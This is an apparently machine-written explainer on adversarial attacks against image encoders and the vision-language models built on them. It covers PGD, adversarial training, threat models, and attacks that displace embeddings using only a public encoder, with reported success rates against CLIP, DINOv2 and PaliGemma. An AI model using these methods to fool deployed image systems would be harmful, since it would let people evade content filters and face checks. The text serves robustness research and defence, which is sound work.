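# Training and testing image encoders to resist attacks beyond norm-bounded perturbations

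## Image encoders, adversarial examples and why the norm bound became standard

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that lie close together, so other software can use the embedding instead of the pixels. Image search, many classifiers and the chatbots that accept photographs all work this way. Anyone who can alter the picture can therefore change the embedding and the output of every system that uses it. The study of such alterations, and of ways to train networks to withstand them, is called adversarial robustness. Since 2013, most research in this field has assumed that the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, a limit expressed with a mathematical norm. Real attackers can also warp a picture, recolour it, cover part of it, write on it or generate a new one.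 Defences against these broader attacks still rely mostly on methods developed for norm-bounded ones.

Most current encoders are vision transformers. They cut the picture into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers in which every patch can influence every other, and the network then pools them into a single vector, the embedding. The SigLIP encoders of *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) return embeddings of 768, 1,024 or 1,152 numbers, depending on the size of the network. In *Clipstral* (2026), Mistral AI describes an open encoder that returns an embedding of 1,024 numbers, rescaled to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings rescaled this way equals the cosine of the angle between them, which serves as the measure of similarity.

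### Training on labels, on captions or on pictures alone

Pretraining is the long first round of training, before anyone adapts the encoder to a task. The oldest method uses images that people have labelled with one class each from a fixed list. The network learns to predict the class, and engineers then remove the last layer and keep the rest as an encoder. ImageNet, the usual dataset, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Google's private JFT dataset had 300 million labelled images by 2017. Labels cost money, and a network trained this way has no output for classes outside the list.

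Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the labels with captions. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. The result was CLIP. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity of every image embedding v with every text embedding t, which gives N² scores, of which only N belong to true pairs. The loss for image i is

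−log [ exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vᵢ·tⱼ) ]

where γ is a scale that the network learns. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images. The loss is low when the true caption scores well above the others in the batch, and with a batch of 32,768 pairs there are 32,767 others. Radford and colleagues had begun with a network that predicted the caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted the caption's words without their order, and the switch to matching whole captions brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency.

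Later encoders apply the same idea at a larger scale. SigLIP treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together. Its successor, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), used a dataset of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. Clipstral uses about 7.6 billion pairs, and its image-text stage ran for 6.1 days on 512 graphics processors.

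Self-supervision needs neither labels nor text. In Meta's DINO family, a "student" network receives a crop of an image and learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's output for another view of the same image. The large DINOv2 encoder learned from about 142 million curated images, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues scaled the method to 7 billion parameters, then compressed the resulting model into smaller ones. DINOv3's pretraining set held 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026).

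Some encoders now combine these recipes. SigLIP 2 adds a student-teacher loss and a masked-patch loss for the last fifth of its training, so *TIPSv2* (2026) classes it under "combined approaches", separately from CLIP and DINOv3. This mixing makes it harder to attribute an encoder's robustness to its type of pretraining.

### What depends on the embedding

The simplest use of an image encoder is classification. An engineer freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on top, which multiplies the embedding by a weight matrix to get a score for each class.

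Zero-shot classification doesn't need even that layer. The text encoder embeds a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the image gets the label whose text embedding is closest to its own. The text embeddings serve as the weight matrix. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard label-trained network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples. SigLIP 2 reaches 85.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. To cause a wrong label, an attacker only needs to move the image embedding closer to another class's text embedding than to the correct one.

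In a vision-language model, the encoder passes its patch vectors to a projection layer, which converts them into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then generates text from the picture and the user's question together. LLaVA, an open model of this kind that robustness researchers often use as a test bed, pairs CLIP's encoder with a language model called Vicuna. Tschannen and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in their version of this set-up, based on earlier evidence that freezing has essentially no effect on quality. Because freezing leaves the encoder unchanged, it also preserves any weaknesses the encoder already had.

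Developers also concentrate on a few encoders. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well a language model performs with them, and SigLIP 2 variants hold the first nine places. Their weights are public, so someone who wants to attack a product built on one of them can prepare the altered picture on an exact copy of its encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that even when they optimised an attack through the encoder and the language model together, the damage came mainly through the encoder's features.

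### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an original. This definition suits attacks that go beyond small pixel changes. For an encoder that does not output classes, a mistake can mean an embedding far from that of the unaltered image.

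An attacker with white-box access knows the network's weights and can compute how the output responds to each pixel, whereas one with black-box access can only submit pictures and observe the answers, often a limited number of times. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool another, even one trained on different pictures. An attacker without access to the target's weights can therefore create adversarial examples using a substitute network, and these may also fool the target.

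To say how large a change is, write δ for the list of differences between the altered picture and the original, with one entry for each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Three norms are in common use:

- The ℓ_∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign.
- The ℓ_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ_1 norm is the sum of the entries, again ignoring signs.

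The perturbation set contains every picture whose difference from the original has a norm no larger than a budget ε. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested their networks on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ_∞, 2 in ℓ_2 and 75 in ℓ_1. Each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. The ℓ_∞ budget lets an attacker change all of them at once, each by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ_2 budget lets the attacker change four values from zero to full, or all of them by about 1.3 steps each. The ℓ_1 budget is enough to repaint 25 pixels from black to white, but spread evenly over the whole picture it changes each value by only about an eighth of a step. The ℓ_∞ budget therefore favours faint changes everywhere, while the ℓ_1 budget favours strong changes in a few places.

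### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Finding the worst picture within a budget is an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss L that is high when the network errs. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a bare encoder it can be the distance between the altered and the original embedding. The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's reference attack. For an ℓ_∞ budget it runs as follows:

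1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, leaving the network's weights fixed.
3. Move each value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Return every value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
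5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the allowed set and θ for the weights,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ).

With a budget of 4, a colour value of 120 on the 8-bit scale may range from 116 to 124. If a step of 2 raises it from 123 to 125, the projection resets it to 124. The third step uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ_∞ norm limits each value separately. With an ℓ_2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

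Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and the average runs over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum the defence. In practice the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then performs an ordinary weight update on the altered pictures instead of the originals. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum for the outer step. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the case for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly,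 with no outliers. That is decent evidence that a gradient-based attacker would not do much better by trying harder. It cannot rule out a rare, much worse picture that gradients do not lead to.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a maximum perturbation of 8 on the 8-bit scale. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training, and it classified 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack. The seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to every weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. Capacity also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD could end up assigning every picture to the same class. These problems become harder to handle with billions of images.

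### How the norm bound became the convention, 2013 to 2021

The set S in the min-max formula can contain any changes, not just norm-bounded ones, and Mądry and colleagues called richer notions of perceptual similarity "an important direction for future research". The norm-bounded set became standard because it removed several practical problems, one after another, as the field developed.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the change with the smallest ℓ_2 norm that produced a chosen wrong label, rather than setting a budget in advance. The changes they found for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, averaged 0.0065 per value. They assumed, as later work did, that a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it is a picture of. The original label then still applies, so a researcher can generate millions of attacked images for training or testing and label them all automatically.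 A less restricted attacker may warp or repaint an object enough to turn it into something else, so researchers can no longer assume that the original label applies.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the ℓ_∞ bound by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. Such changes can still do harm because their effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with signs chosen to match the weights, shifts the output by εmn, which can be large when n is large. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient and is fast enough to use during training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten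 digits, adversarial training with this method cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They used an ε of 0.25 there, far above the precision of the data, and justified it by noting that people can still read the digits. Later bounds of 4/255 and 8/255 also exceed the data's precision, so they too rest on the premise that the label stays the same.

The linear model also shows why a norm bound makes proof possible. A change within an ℓ_∞ budget of ε can lower a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If the correct class leads by more than that, no attack within the budget can succeed, and this can be proved without running one. The calculation is much harder for deep networks, but the simple shape of the set still helps, and it led to two kinds of provable defence. One computes deterministic bounds, and the other, randomised smoothing,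 classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) surveyed the field and noted that these defences still trailed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A proof also needs an exact description of the set, which "all pictures that a person would call unchanged" does not provide.

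The same vagueness would stop PGD at its fourth step, the projection back into the allowed set. Croce and Hein note that this projection has a closed form for ℓ_∞ and ℓ_2. The ℓ_∞ projection clips each value of the perturbation, and the ℓ_2 projection rescales the whole perturbation once. Both take very little compute compared with a pass through the network. Without such a formula, every step of every attack on every training image would need a separate search to get back into the allowed set.

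By 2020, reported robustness figures were unreliable because new defences kept failing under better attacks. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to the PGD attack. Its fixed step size suits only some networks. And when a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so the attack stalls even though the network may be no more robust. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

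Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress slows and resume from the best image so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of output differences that stays the same when the outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model 5,000 times and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

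A year later Croce, Andriushchenko, Hein and colleagues turned the test into a leaderboard, *RobustBench*. It fixed the perturbation budgets (8/255 in ℓ_∞ and 0.5 in ℓ_2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ_∞ for ImageNet), ran AutoAttack on every entry and published more than 120 evaluations. Its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because an attack can prove that an image is vulnerable but its failure does not prove the image safe. A certificate gives a lower bound. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. RobustBench excluded defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation at inference, because standard attacks could not be relied on to test them.

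Researchers studying norm-bounded attacks shared a dataset, an attack and a numerical measure, so a new training method had an existing result to beat. No broader kind of attack could offer this at the time. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient", and Gilmer and colleagues had already disputed that such changes model real attackers at all.

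The norm bound arose for small classifiers, but researchers now apply it to vision-language models as well. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to test LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and Malik and colleagues define their attack on a vision-language model with an ℓ_∞ bound. Resisting norm-bounded attacks remains an unsolved problem for these models too. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder "almost completely fails" at a bound of 8/255.

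### A shifted edge

A norm can be a very poor measure of how noticeable a change to an image is. Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel picture is black and the right half is white. If the boundary moves one pixel to the left, one column of 224 pixels goes from black to white, so 672 colour values change by the full range of 1. Hardly anyone would notice, yet this change far exceeds an ℓ_∞ budget of 4/255, while changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 stays within it.

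| | ℓ_∞ | ℓ_2 | ℓ_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets in Singh and colleagues' tests | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 2 | 75 |
| Every value moved by 4/255 | about 0.016 | about 6.1 | about 2,361 |
| Edge shifted by one pixel | 1 | about 25.9 | 672 |

The shifted edge is about 64 times the ℓ_∞ budget, 13 times the ℓ_2 budget and nine times the ℓ_1 budget. Which change is larger also depends on the norm. The shift is more than four times as large as the faint change everywhere when measured by ℓ_2, but less than a third as large by ℓ_1. Gilmer and colleagues point out more generally that moving a whole picture by one pixel is subtle to people but, for most pictures, large in any ℓ_p norm.

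A larger budget does not solve this problem. An ℓ_2 budget of 25.9 would allow the shifted edge, but it would also let an attacker repaint a patch of nearly 15 by 15 pixels, which is enough to erase a small object and make the original label wrong. The ℓ_∞ budget would have to be 1, which would let an attacker replace the image with any other. Mądry and colleagues observed that once the ℓ_∞ budget exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

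## Stating what the attacker may change, know and want

No norm budget includes a shifted edge but excludes a repainted object, so a defender has to decide which changes count before choosing how to train. That decision is part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. A robustness figure is meaningful only relative to a threat model. An encoder that withstands faint noise may still fail when someone draws a line across the picture, and whether that failure matters depends on who would want to fool the product built on the encoder.

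For images, the core of a threat model is a perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of the image x that the attacker may submit. A condition on labels goes with it: a person who sees the altered image would still give it the original's label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use an oracle O for this, an idealised labeller that returns the true class of any image, or a "garbage class" if the image shows nothing recognisable. An altered image x′ is then a successful attack on a classifier f if

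x′ ∈ S(x), O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x).

Researchers who use a norm ball for S(x) usually assume the middle condition instead of checking it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues) defines the set more generally. It assigns a threat d(x, δ) to each change δ of an image x, and S(x) contains the images produced by changes whose threat is at most ε. A norm is a special case in which d depends only on δ. The paper also notes that robust accuracy is usually defined by comparing the network's answer with the label of the original image, not the altered one. This measures whether the answer stays the same, which amounts to correctness only where the label condition holds.

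### What attackers are free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the freedom they have over the input, and looked for a real product that each kind might attack.

| Action space | What limits the attacker | Realistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Receives an image, and nobody may be able to tell the result from it | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Receives an image, which must still show the same particular thing | Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
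| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that an observer would take for an ordinary input | One of a group banned from a building, disguised to pass a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries the required content | A spammer who draws an advertisement as an image to get it past a filter |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

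Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture, add a thick border or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate these changes to see the match. The banned group has no starting image, because its members choose who goes in and what disguise that person wears. Neither does the spammer, who makes the image from scratch. A limit on the distance from a starting image therefore can't be applied to either of them.

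The empty cell in the first row matters most for the norm bound, because small norm-bounded changes come closest to that row. Attackers often gain something from subtlety, such as more time before anyone notices. But Gilmer and colleagues found no case that required it, and an attacker whose subtle change fails can try a visible one. They give the example of the altered stop sign, which papers often cite as a danger to self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They searched in 2018 and call their scenarios sketches, so the empty cell doesn't prove that no such attacker exists, but anyone who assumes one should name an example.

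The set of changes an attacker can make also depends on the people around the system, because they tolerate different changes. People who watch pirated content cooperate with the attacker, a guard opposes the attacker, and someone who comes across a harassing photo on social media does neither.

The choice of starting picture also matters. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images and hopes the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on such images, so it makes this attack easier even as it blocks others.

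### Harmless changes outside the ball, harmful ones inside

A norm ball leaves out other harmless changes besides the shifted edge. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ_∞ changes of 0.3. Changing only background pixels away from the digit's strokes reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line through the digit at a random angle also caused it to misclassify digits, after a median of six attempts. The digits stayed legible in both cases, but the changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain digits of other classes.

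A ball can also contain changes that alter the label, and here a defence does active harm. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure within a budget ε:

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, the network changes its answer although the true label is assumed to stay the same. This is the ordinary kind.
- In an invariance adversarial example, the true label changes and the network keeps its old answer.

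They show, for instance, a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while a network trained for robustness still answers 3.

They argue that no budget avoids both failures. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class lie closer to x than any image of another class. Pixel norms are not aligned. If ε* is the size of the smallest change that turns x into another class, then for an x where alignment fails, some change that preserves the class is larger than ε*. Training with a budget up to ε* does not protect the network against that change, while training with a larger budget teaches it to ignore a change that alters the class. An aligned distance is not readily available, because having one would amount to solving the classification task. Each new image could be given the label of its nearest labelled example, and that label would always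 be right.

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits. For each, they searched the training digits of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the test digit towards that match within an ℓ_∞ budget of 0.4. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

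One network they tested has a proven accuracy of at least 87% under every change within this budget. On the automatic examples, it returned the original digit's label 96% of the time, as expected from the guarantee, but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof correctly establishes that the network's answer stays the same within the budget, but some changes within the budget alter the right answer.

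Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Within the dataset, a feature such as the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and an ℓ_∞ change of 0.4 cannot change it. A network can therefore rely on that feature and score well. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

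The budget determines how much of this carries over to photographs. The MNIST budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the 4/255 that researchers commonly use on ImageNet, so the MNIST numbers can't be used as estimates for current encoders. The problem grows as a defender enlarges the ball to cover more attacks. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple using an ℓ_2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which an ℓ_∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

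### Measuring threat by direction

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which depends on the image and on the direction of the change as well as its size. The idea is that pictures of other classes show which directions are dangerous. To score a change δ to an image x:

1. From every class except that of x, pick 50 training images that are spread out enough to represent the class. For ImageNet this gives 999 × 50 = 49,950 images.
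2. For each picked image x̃, compute the direction that leads from x to it, u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂. This direction is "unsafe", because going far enough along it ends at a picture with a different label.
3. Take the dot product ⟨δ, u⟩, which measures how far δ goes in that direction, and replace negative values with zero.
4. Divide by half the distance between x and x̃. The halfway point stands in for the unknown place where the label changes.
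5. Keep the largest result over all the picked images.

In one line,

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ].

Moving halfway towards x̃ scores 1 for that direction, and moving all the way scores 2. For example, if a picture has only two grey values, (0.5, 0.5), and the only picture of another class is x̃ = (1, 0.5), then raising the first value by 0.25 has a threat of 1. Lowering it by 0.25, or changing the second value by 0.25 either way, has a threat of 0. All these changes have the same ℓ_∞ size.

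The demonstration on a real image makes four changes to a photo of a rose hip. Each change has an ℓ_∞ size of 240/255, nearly the maximum possible.

| Change to the photo | Projected Displacement | Still a rose hip? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger colour saturation | 0.38 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 1.30 | Yes |
| Change into an image of another class | 3.16 | No |

The label-changing image has by far the highest threat, but a threshold of 1, which Muthukumar and colleagues use to separate low from high threat, would also exclude the harmless blur. In a larger test, they applied 150 common corruptions, such as fog, blur and compression at five strengths each, to 5,000 ImageNet images. Many of the corruptions were as large in ℓ_∞ as the difference between two photos of different classes. With Projected Displacement, a threshold could admit most corruptions and exclude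 the label-changing differences, though severe weather effects and colour changes scored high.

Existing attacks such as PGD can also use this set. The set is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each picked image, and the threat d(x, δ) grows in proportion to the change δ. Multiplying δ by ε/d(x, δ) therefore brings an excessive change back into the set, as PGD requires. This takes more computation than clipping, because evaluating d once on an image with 150,528 values takes about 7.5 billion multiplications.

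Muthukumar and colleagues then tested six published robust networks, but the test covered fewer changes than the definition allows. They ran AutoAttack with an ℓ_∞ budget of 16/255 and projected the results into the low-threat set. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. The test removed changes from the norm ball and added none of the large harmless ones outside it, so accuracy under the best possible attack could not fall. How those networks fare against low-threat changes of any size remains open.

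Because the method compares whole pictures pixel by pixel, it can assign a near-zero threat to a change that alters the label. Suppose the object that gives a photo its label covers 1% of the picture, and an attacker replaces it with the matching 1% of a photo from another class. If the two photos differ about as much there as elsewhere, the threat in the direction of the second photo is about 0.02. Muthukumar and colleagues offer a variant that counts only the pixels inside a mask drawn around the object, which should help where someone can supply the mask.

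Projected Displacement also needs the image's class and labelled training images from every other class. This suits a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but an encoder is used for tasks its makers may not know about. Turning one breed of dog into another, for example, changes the correct label for a breed classifier but not for a pet detector. The label condition for an encoder must therefore specify which tasks it covers or use a stricter rule, such as requiring that people see no relevant difference.

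### Attacks that need only the public encoder

Researchers call a threat model "low-assumption" when it puts few limits on the form of the changes, for example by letting an attacker alter a picture in any way that preserves its content. They also use the term when the attacker is assumed to know little about the target. The random line through a digit is low-assumption in both senses, since it is a large visible change and requires no access to weights or training data. Most work on encoders has reduced what the attacker is assumed to know but kept a norm bound on the change.

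In the usual scenario, a company builds a private product on a public encoder. The attacker can download the encoder f but knows nothing about the layers on top. Two objectives are available. To displace the embedding, the attacker looks for

the x′ in S(x) that minimises cos( f(x′), f(x) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity. To imitate a target image t, the attacker looks for

the x′ in S(x) that minimises the distance between f(x′) and f(t).

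PGD solves both with a change of loss function, and neither requires class names, labels or queries to the product. For displacement, the similarity is already at its maximum at the unaltered picture, so the gradient there is zero. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point nearby.

An attacker who only tries to displace an image's embedding from its original position can do nearly as much damage as one who targets a known task. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran 50 PGD steps with a limit of 8/255 and scaled the changes to an average of about 2.5 levels on the 8-bit scale. They first subtracted the mean embedding of a set of training images, because some encoders' embeddings all lie to one side of the origin, which makes raw cosine similarities uninformative. On a small DINOv2 encoder, the attack reduced classification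 accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and a standard segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation reduced that score slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

The same method cut CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, from 56% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a vision-language model, using only its SigLIP encoder and without running the language model. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended questions about images and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions.

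The attack in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) needed a budget of only 2/255. It displaces both the embedding and the attention weights, which determine how much each image patch influences the others. It succeeded on 97% to 98% of ImageNetV2 images for three vision transformers, while PGD with the correct labels succeeded on nearly 100%. Displacing the embedding alone achieved 96.5% to 98.1%, so the attention term added very little for classification.

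Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, altered cat photos to imitate the embeddings of dog photos, and vice versa, then passed them to a classifier that the attack had not used. Ten rounds of adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder, MOCOv2, halved the success rate of a five-step attack but left that of a 50-step attack about the same. The images that succeeded against the fine-tuned encoder had stronger distortions, which resembled real features and which a person checking the images could notice. Whether the fine-tuning helped therefore depends on whether the threat model includes such a person.

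They also offer ways to measure an attack's success without labels. Breakaway risk is the probability that an image, displaced as far as the budget allows, ends up closer to some other random image than to its original. Overlap risk is the probability that two images can be altered so that the encoder confuses them. Among the self-supervised models in their tests that had no adversarial training, AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk and the lowest overlap risk. Because an encoder can do comparatively well on one risk and badly on the other, a claim of robustness has to specify which risk it covers.

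### When the attacker's copy differs from the target

The attacks described so far used an exact copy of the victim's encoder. Many companies fine-tune the encoder first, and Pulfer and colleagues measured how much this protects them. They used the public encoder to create altered images, then tested those images on fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, gave little protection.

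| Encoder | Accuracy under attack, frozen | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. They trained 352 classifiers on 21 public encoders and compared about 20,000 pairs of attacked and target models. Knowing whether the victim had trained the whole network or only the last layers mattered most to the attacker. Knowing the victim's dataset came second, and knowing the number of added layers hardly mattered. Attacking the bare encoder usually worked better than attacking a substitute classifier built on guesses about the victim, and it worked nearly as well as an attack with full access to the weights.

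They also report that it beat a strong black-box attack, but this comparison is weak. The black-box attack had 10 queries per image, though they say such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000. The encoders were also older and smaller than those in current use.

An attacker may not know which encoder the victim chose. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, point out that public download counts make it easy to guess, and that attacking several popular encoders at once guards against a wrong guess. They perturbed images to displace their embeddings, with a budget of 16/255. Perturbations computed using two CLIP encoders cut the average accuracy of other CLIP models at naming pet breeds to 7.9%. The same perturbations cut a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 38.1%, although DINOv2 learns without text. Adding a smaller DINOv2 to the two CLIP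 encoders lowered the classifier's accuracy to 2.5%.

Pulfer and colleagues, by contrast, found transfer between different encoders rare and hard to predict. Inkawhich and colleagues' larger perturbation budget may explain some of the difference, though they still saw severe damage between CLIP models at 8/255. They also used known methods for improving transfer, such as randomly resizing the image at each step, while Pulfer and colleagues ran plain PGD and report that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped. This difference in method seems the likelier cause, but neither study isolates its effect. Pulfer and colleagues' result is therefore weak grounds for a defender to assume that attacks will not transfer, because their attack was not designed to.

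Inkawhich and colleagues also pursued a less familiar aim. A classifier built on a general encoder needs some way to reject pictures that belong to none of its classes, and displacing a valid picture's embedding can make the classifier reject it. To get an invalid picture accepted instead, they started from random noise and moved its embedding towards the text embedding of a single class name. A CLIP model that the attack had not used gave these images the chosen label 78% of the time for pet breeds and 94% for a set of 20 ImageNet classes. The attacker needed one class name and no photographs. This attack is the exception to the norm-bounded pattern, because an image kept close to random noise doesn't have to resemble anything real. The attacker is more like the thief with the stolen phone, who can submit any input.

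The other attacks give the attacker no more knowledge than a real one would have, but require each pixel to stay within a few steps of its original value. Few real attackers have reason to keep to this limit, so passing these tests does not show that a defence resists the changes they would make.

### A checklist for a complete threat model

The statement should also specify whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them, as developers of spam filters do. Makers of public encoders release fixed weights first, so their encoders have to withstand any attack that someone devises later, which is much harder.

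The other is how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy, and a defence pays off only when

p > clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain).

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy in exchange for a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Even if the undefended network got every attacked image wrong, the defence would reduce total errors only if more than about 15% of inputs were attacks. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for another defence was 7.1%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so the defence can be worthwhile at a much smaller share of attacks if a single successful one would be disastrous.

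The right-hand column fills in the checklist for an invented photo-sharing site that blocks re-uploads of private photos someone has reported.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The system: which encoder, which of its outputs, what sits on top, and how much fine-tuning it has had | A frozen SigLIP 2 encoder; the site blocks uploads whose embedding is too similar to that of a reported photo |
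| The attacker's aim and the test of success | Displacement; similarity falls below the blocking threshold |
| The starting picture | The reported photo, with no choice of another |
| The changes in S(x), with a range for each, and whether they combine | Cropping, borders, recolouring, added text and re-photographing a screen, in any combination |
| What must stay the same, for which task, and who judges it | Raters can still recognise the person in the photo |
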